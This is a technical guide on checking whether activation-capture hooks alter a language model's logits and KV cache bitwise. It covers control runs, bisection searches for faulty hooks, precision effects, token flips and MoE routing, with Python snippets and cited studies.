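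### Positive controls

If H matches U1, the hook may be harmless, or the test may be unable to detect a change. For example, a typo might make the script compare U1 with itself, or the compiled model might never call the hook. If the test works, a positive control, which is a hook that deliberately changes one element, should produce a difference.

```python
def nudge(module, inputs, output):
    x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
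    x[0, -1, 0] += 1

def flip_last_bit(module, inputs, output):
    output.view(torch.int16)[0, -1, 0] ^= 1
```

The researcher registers `nudge` on the module that the capture hook reads, in the same way as that hook. This test shows that hooks on the module run and that a change there reaches the output. With `nudge` on the MLP of layer 5, the first mismatch in the cache should be in layer 6, so it also tests the claim about where changes appear.

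If `nudge` produces no difference, rounding may have absorbed the change. Suppose the residual stream contains 1,024 at that position and the MLP adds 0.5. In bf16, values just above 1,024 are 8 apart, so the sum rounds to 1,024 whether the MLP adds 0.5 or 1.5. The researcher should try a larger change or another element before looking for a fault in the script.

`flip_last_bit` tests whether the comparison can detect the smallest possible change. It belongs on the final layer that produces the logits, often called `lm_head`, where no later addition can round the change away. The code is written for 16-bit models; an fp32 model needs `torch.int32`. Every logits entry should differ from U1's in exactly one element. The KV cache should match, because all runs receive the same saved tokens. An `assert_close` comparison with default settings would normally miss this change, since one bf16 step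 is within its tolerance.

The script has to remove the controls before any other run because they write to the model's tensors. A final unhooked run that matches U1 confirms that the controls had no lasting effect on the output.

### Which configurations to test

A hook can change the output in some configurations but not in others, so the test needs to vary the conditions under which the known faults appear.

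| Factor | Settings to include | Example of a fault that one setting alone could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dtype | The experiment's own, and fp32 if anyone will use it | An in-place edit after `float()` damages only the fp32 model |
| Attention implementation | The one in the experiment, with and without a request for weights | The request switches to unfused attention |
| Batch size | 1 and the experiment's own | The library uses another kernel for a single row |
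| Prompt length | Short, typical and longest | The compiler fuses operations only for some token counts |
| Phase | Prefill and decode | A hook returns an old activation from the second pass onwards |
| Execution | Eager and compiled, with CUDA graphs if the engine uses them | A capture forces extra rounding only in compiled code |
| Hooks | Each alone, and all together | Captures interact |

Every call to `run` covers both prefill and decode. If the other factors have 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2 settings, testing every combination takes 96 configurations of four runs each. Starting from the experiment's own configuration and changing one factor at a time takes only 8 configurations, but it can miss faults that need two conditions at once, such as the vLLM failure that required both an L4 GPU and the compiler. The combination that produced the published results therefore needs its own test.

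In eager mode, testing all the hooks together first is efficient. If the output matches, testing each hook separately adds little. If the output differs and a single hook is responsible, testing half of the remaining hooks each round finds the one responsible among 32 in five rounds.

With a compiled model, each set of hooks can produce a different program, so a match with all hooks attached doesn't guarantee a match with only one. Each of the four runs needs its own compiler reset, compilation and warm-up, and the hooked run should clear `captured` after its warm-up. Comparing U1 with U2 then also tests whether recompiling alone changes any bits. `DynamicCache` grows with every token, so a fixed-length cache, which Hugging Face describes as compatible with `torch.compile`, suits these runs better.

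Records from different shapes should stay separate. AWS Neuron's tool sorts captures into folders by phase and size, such as a prefill of size 128 or a decode step at batch size 1, so a researcher can compare captures that match in both.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants the normalized queries in layer 12 of a 28-layer bf16 model. A custom operator copies them in both eager and compiled mode. The prompt has 200 tokens and the continuation has 32, which makes 33 forward passes. Each run yields 33 sets of logits, 56 cache tensors and 2 generator states.

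| Comparison | Logits that differ (of 33) | Cache tensors that differ (of 56) | First layer that differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager: U1 and U2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Eager: U1 and H | 0 | 0 | None |
| Eager: U1 and U3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Eager: U1 and `nudge` | 33 | 30 | 13 |
| Compiled: U1 and U2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Compiled: U1 and H | 33 | 30 | 13 |
| Compiled: U1 and U3 | 0 | 0 | None |

The generator states match throughout, and the hook recorded 33 tensors in each hooked run.

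Both control pairs match, so each setup reproduces its own output, and recompiling the model doesn't change it. In eager mode, H matches U1, so the capture left the model's output unchanged. Running `nudge` on the same module shows that the test would have detected a change there.

The compiled model's output changes when the hook is attached and returns to its original bits when the hook is removed, so the capture causes the change. The keys and values match at layer 12 but differ at layer 13, so the change enters between those two points, where the model uses layer 12's queries. The same token has the highest logit in all 33 passes, so comparing greedy tokens would have missed the change.

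This capture is read-only in the eager configuration but not in the compiled one. The researcher can study the eager model or look for a capture point that leaves the compiled model's output unchanged.

The eager result shows only that capturing layer 12's queries left the logits and KV cache bitwise identical for this model, prompt, dtype, batch size and attention implementation, on this GPU and with these software versions. It may not hold for a 2,000-token prompt or a batch of eight, because the library may use different kernels for those.

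It is safer to extend the result to other prompts of the same length, because the same shapes usually mean the same kernels. A rounding step added by a capture would probably change some of the many thousands of numbers in a tensor for almost any prompt. But some faults depend on the prompt's content. A hook may contain a branch that runs only for unusually large activations, or it may convert to fp16 and overflow on a rare token. Testing several varied prompts, including some from the real experiment, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

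## When the bits differ: find the cause and judge its size

If the control pair matches but the hooked run H differs from U1, the quickest way to find the cause is usually to locate the first layer that differs, identify the hook responsible, replace it with simpler ones, and then change one setting at a time. Every run should again use the same saved tokens.

### Find the layer, then the hook

If the KV caches first differ at layer 13, the possible causes are hooks on layer 12's queries, attention and MLP, and on layer 13's first normalization and key and value projections.

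If the first mismatch comes before any hooked layer, the capture tool has probably changed how the whole model runs, for example by switching the attention implementation. When the only hook is in layer 20, a change to that layer's output can't explain keys that already differ in layer 1.

TransformerLens uses a similar search to find why its version of a model disagrees with the original, and its guide lists common causes in order of frequency. The most common is a mismatch in the rotary position settings, which leaves the queries, keys and values close but the logits wrong. Bakshi's two copies of SmolLM2 fit that pattern. Someone who sees this pattern in a hook test should check that both runs used the same loaded model.

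If several hooks remain under suspicion, testing them by halves is faster than testing each one:

```python
def culprits(names):
    if not changes_output(names):
        return []
    if len(names) == 1:
        return [names]
    half = len(names) // 2
    found = culprits(names[:half]) + culprits(names[half:])
    return found or [names]
```

`changes_output` is a placeholder for a function that attaches only the named hooks, runs the model and returns `True` if the result differs from U1. If only one of 32 hooks changes the output, the search takes 11 tests, one for the full set and two at each of five levels. It tests both halves each time because more than one hook may be responsible.

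If a group of hooks changes the output but neither of its halves does, the hooks interact, and the function returns the whole group. This can happen in a compiled model, which must be recompiled for every test. After the search, the researcher should test the remaining hooks together, because a hook that changes the output by itself can hide an interaction among the others.

PyTorch's DebugMode, still a prototype, can narrow the search further. For a compiled model, it lists the kernels Inductor generated, with hashes of their tensors before and after each call. A kernel's name can include the operation it performs, as in `triton_poi_fused_relu_0` from PyTorch's example. If the unhooked log has one kernel where the hooked log has two, the capture has probably split a fusion.

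For CUDA graphs, NVIDIA's *Debugging Strategies* recommends running the same input in eager mode and through graph replay, then comparing saved tensors to find where they diverge. It suggests comparing both values and statistics such as the mean and maximum. The values matter more here because two tensors with different bits can have the same mean and maximum.

### Replace the hook with simpler ones

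Once the search has identified a hook, two simpler versions help to show which part of it matters:

```python
def empty(module, inputs, output):
    pass

def copy_only(module, inputs, output):
    x = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    captured.append(x.detach().clone())
```

As in the earlier test of PyTorch's fast path, if the output changes with `empty`, the presence of a hook is enough to cause the change. If only `copy_only` and the original hook change it, the copy is the likely cause. If only the original does, the fault is probably in its own code.

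`copy_only` has to store the clone, because a compiler may delete a copy that nothing uses. If the original hook uses a custom operator, `copy_only` should use one too, because Inductor can't fuse a custom operator the way it can fuse an ordinary copy.

### Change one setting at a time

The last step is to change the dtype, the attention implementation or the compilation setting, one at a time. Each change must apply to both the hooked and unhooked runs, and each needs a new control pair.

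Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes an automated search of this kind for a related problem, per-example gradients that change when a program batches the examples. The tool first switches to PyTorch's basic attention implementation. If that isn't enough, it tries fp32 with TF32 multiplication, then full fp32. This order of increasing compute also suits hook tests, since the first setting that removes the difference may be good enough for the experiment.

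TF32 is a faster mode for fp32 multiplication in which the GPU reads only the first 10 fraction bits of each input. PyTorch leaves it off by default for matrix multiplication, but a program may have turned it on. An fp32 test run with TF32 on is much less precise than it appears.

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An empty hook changes the output | The hook turns off a fast path or breaks the compiled graph |
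| A plain copy changes compiled bf16 output but not fp32 or eager output | Extra rounding at the capture point |
| Only the original hook changes the output, even in eager mode | An in-place edit or a returned value |
| Eager fp32 output changes but bf16 output doesn't | An edit after a call such as `float()`, which copies in bf16 but not in fp32 |
| The difference disappears when both runs use unfused attention | The capture tool switched the attention implementation |
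| Prefill matches but decode differs | The hook returns an old activation, or the tool changes how decode runs |
| The difference disappears when a server handles one request at a time | The hook changed which requests share a batch |

These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it. The researcher should correct the suspected fault and check that the bits then match.

A difference can also disappear by chance when a setting changes the tensor shapes. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran sequences through a small Qwen2.5 model in bf16, first alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the gap between the top two logits at 55% of positions when sequences had 288 tokens, but at none when they had 320. In batches of 8, the gap changed at 54% of positions in the 320-token sequences. A hook that alters batching could therefore pass a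 test at one prompt length and fail it at another.

### The fp64 check and what it misses

To separate rounding from bugs, TransformerLens also recommends running both sides of the comparison in fp64, a 64-bit format with 52 fraction bits. If the difference shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, it came from rounding, and if it stays about the same size, it came from a bug.

The drop is about eight orders of magnitude because fp64 has 29 more fraction bits than fp32, and 2²⁹ is about 540 million. The drop from bf16 should be much larger, because fp64 has 45 more fraction bits than bf16, and 2⁴⁵ is about 35 trillion.

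If a hook rounds activations to bf16 and returns them, it still introduces errors of up to about 0.4% in an fp64 model, so the difference hardly shrinks and the check correctly indicates a bug. If a capture only forces a compiled bf16 model to store an intermediate value, the difference should almost vanish in fp64, because storing an fp64 value in fp64 loses no precision.

But a hook that adds rounding in bf16 still changes the bf16 model's output, whatever the fp64 result. The fp64 model also runs different kernels. For example, FlashAttention doesn't accept fp64 inputs, so the program must compute attention another way. The fp64 check therefore tests the hook's logic, not the original bf16 execution.

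Rerunning in fp64 can even miss an error in the logic. The earlier hook that calls `output.float()` and then subtracts the mean in place corrupts an fp32 model. In an fp64 model, `float()` creates a new fp32 tensor, so the subtraction doesn't affect the model and the difference falls to zero. The researcher would wrongly conclude that rounding had caused the original difference.

TransformerLens also publishes the largest differences it typically sees between its own version of a model and Hugging Face's:

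| Setting | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, unfused attention | Below 0.00005 |
| fp32, SDPA | Below 0.0005 |
| bf16, unfused attention | Below 0.01 |

With fp32 and unfused attention, one project treats a difference of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. That threshold comes from its experience of matching two implementations, which can legitimately round in different places. A hook test compares one implementation with itself, so if the control pair matches exactly, the expected difference is zero. A difference of 0.00001 is then a real effect of the hook or of something that changed with it.

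The bf16 threshold of 0.01 is also too small for most logits stored in bf16. Above 2, neighbouring bf16 values are at least 0.0156 apart, so even the smallest possible change exceeds the threshold.

### When a tiny difference changes a token

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a token to flip at temperature 0. If the leading token has logit *a*, a competitor has logit *b*, and the two change by Δa and Δb, the competitor overtakes when

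Δb − Δa > a − b

Suppose the top two logits are 20.25 and 20. If both rise by 0.5, the gap stays at 0.25 and the token doesn't change. If the first falls by 0.125 and the second rises by 0.25, the second is now larger, 20.25 to 20.125, and the token changes. If no logit changes by more than *c*, the gap can shrink by at most 2*c*, so the token can't change where the gap is larger than 2*c*.

In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main test, batching flipped 62 of 32,640 token choices in fp16. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the gap was below 0.05. In a separate comparison of dtypes on one GPU, batching flipped 320 choices in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. Repeating the unbatched run flipped none in any dtype, so batching caused the flips.

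Exact ties make bf16 especially sensitive. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that bf16 logits typically lie 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, so two candidates can easily have the same value. The top two logits tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, ranging from 0.15% to 6.21% across models and texts. At these steps, even the smallest change to either logit can decide the token.

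The following function measures the size of a change from two saved sets of logits, such as `U1["logits 0"]` and `H["logits 0"]`:

```python
def size_of_change(a, b):
    a, b = a.float(), b.float()
    first, second = a.topk(2, dim=-1).values.unbind(-1)
    change = (a - b).abs().amax(-1)
    at_risk = (change > 0) & (first - second <= 2 * change)
    tv = (a.softmax(-1) - b.softmax(-1)).abs().sum(-1) / 2
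    return {"largest change": change.max().item(),
            "at risk": at_risk.sum().item(),
            "flipped": (a.argmax(-1) != b.argmax(-1)).sum().item(),
            "total variation": tv.mean().item()}
```

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If "yes" falls from 60% to 59% and "no" rises from 40% to 41%, the total variation is 0.01. Felicio measured it on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models and found a median of 1.05 flips (changed tokens) per unit of total variation. At that ratio, an average total variation of 0.01 would correspond to about one changed token in 100. But most of those copies differed from the original far more than a hooked model normally would, and at the smallest perturbations most flips came from exact ties. For a hook, it is better to count the flips directly and report total variation alongside them.

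### Expert routing can flip too

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and the model uses only those with the highest scores. Suppose it uses the top two experts, and the three highest scores are 1.50, 1.21 and 1.20. Raising the third score by 0.02 would replace the second expert with the third, so the token would pass through different weights.

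TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports the effect on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in half precision. The absolute error in the logits, compared with the default model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. This figure again compares two implementations rather than runs with and without a hook. A standard deviation is also a poor guide to the few tokens whose experts changed. To reduce the error, TransformerLens recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise dtype.

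*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found that routing decisions can also differ between the engine that generates text and the one that trains the model, which makes the two engines disagree more than they do for dense models. Its remedy is to record the experts chosen during generation and reuse them in training. A researcher who replays served text through a hooked model could do the same if the server recorded the routing.

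If most tokens' entries in a layer's KV cache differ only in their last bits but a few differ greatly, a routing flip in the previous layer is a plausible cause.

Recording the routing need not have any such effect when there is no rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that runs models entirely in integers, so the order of addition can't change a sum. A read-only hook that recorded the chosen experts left the hash of the output unchanged. The same system ran two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The unchanged hash is consistent with rounding being the cause, but it doesn't show that a routing hook is safe in a floating-point model.

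### Fixed text and free generation

With saved tokens, a flip at one step can't affect the text at later steps. In free generation, it can change everything that follows.

Small flip rates add up over a long answer. If 0.19% of tokens flip, as in the fp16 test above, and the flips are independent, a 500-token answer has about a 61% chance of containing at least one flip. This can happen even if the numerical error doesn't grow. *MarginGate* (2026), which studied flips caused by batching in bf16, found no measurable drift in the keys and values before the first flip.

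To measure what can follow a flip, Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 school mathematics problems in bf16 and fp16. Repeated runs in the same format were identical, but the two formats gave different text for 59 problems. In 24 of these, the answers also differed in length, by up to 236 tokens. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format made 19% of final answers switch between right and wrong.

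Different text can still give the same result. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote token-for-token identical programs in the two formats for only 26.2% of problems, but for 97.6% of problems the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed.

Yuan and colleagues tested free generation across 12 configurations that combined two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran two reasoning models and two ordinary ones on five benchmarks at temperature 0. For each benchmark, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations. For response length, they calculated it for each problem and then averaged over the problems.

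| Model and benchmark | Measure | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| | Length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| | Length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | Accuracy (percentage points) | 1.71 | About 0 | About 0 |
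| | Length (tokens) | 211 | 48 | 0 |

The accuracy figure of 9.15 looks large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.33 points. The lengths vary so much partly because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the ordinary ones. On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged across configurations in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

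None of these runs tested a hook, and changing the GPU or the number of GPUs usually alters more of the computation than a capture does. The study shows how much small numerical changes can affect free generation, but it doesn't show how large a hook's effect will be.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared probabilities instead of text. They placed ten exam questions, one at a time, in batches of 2 to 16 prompts and repeated each setting 50 times. They compared the runs only up to the first token where one diverged, so the preceding text was always the same. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, all in bf16.

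About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was greatest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits themselves varied about equally for likely and unlikely tokens, so the softmax accounts for the pattern. With two candidate tokens, raising the gap between their logits by 0.125 has these effects:

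| Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.113% |
| 50% | 53.1% |
| 99% | 99.12% |

Small changes in probability can matter when the software samples tokens at random. At temperature 0, moving a token's probability from 60% to 61% doesn't change the choice, since that token was already the most likely. With sampling, the same shift changes the choice whenever the random number falls between 0.60 and 0.61, so the output can change even without a near-tie between tokens.

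Findings differ on how batch size affects these variations. Fu and colleagues found that the variations grew with batch size, Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost no effect on the variations' typical size. The experiments used different models, baselines and measures, so none of their figures can be used as a general tolerance for a hook. The control pair from the researcher's own setup is a better reference.

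### Options when the difference remains

Moving the hook is the best option if the researcher can answer the same question with another tensor. Inputs and outputs of matrix multiplications are good candidates, since they made up most of DMI-Lib's harmless capture points. The researcher can then recompute the value they need after the run, as can be done for attention weights.

If the hook has to stay where it is, the baseline can include the same copy. In a steering experiment, for example, the unsteered run can also write the activation to memory and then discard the copy. Both runs then include the extra rounding step, so it can't explain the difference between them. However, both now differ from the original model, so the results apply to the model with the hook in place.

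Yuan and colleagues report that running the whole model in fp32 greatly reduces the effect of rounding but takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 one at a time for each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across configurations. Either method changes the baseline, so the researcher needs to check that the behaviour under study still occurs.

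Using fp32 for only part of the model is less predictable. Du and colleagues tried to make bf16 and fp16 runs agree by recomputing the final layer, which produces the logits, in fp32. Extending fp32 to earlier layers lowered the share of identical answers from 63% to 44%.

If none of these options suits the experiment, the remaining one is to report the difference beside that of the control pair. For the earlier worked case, with invented numbers, the report might read:

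Capturing layer 12's queries in the compiled bf16 model changed the logits in all 33 forward passes. On fixed text, the largest logit change was 0.125 and the mean total variation was 0.002. The top token was the same in every pass. Two unhooked runs were bitwise identical. The test used a batch size of 1, with 200 prompt tokens and 32 saved continuation tokens.

If the experiment generates text freely, the report should also give the share of prompts whose text changed and the effect on the final result, such as accuracy.

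On a busy server the control pair may not match. In that case, one comparison can't separate the hook's effect from ordinary variation, and the researcher needs many runs, alternating between hooked and unhooked so that changes in traffic affect both. Fu and colleagues give the standard error of a measured standard deviation as about σ/√(2(N − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation and N the number of runs. That is 35% of σ with five runs and 10% with 50. If the hooked runs differ from the unhooked ones no more than the unhooked runs differ among themselves, the hook may still have an effect too small for the test to detect.
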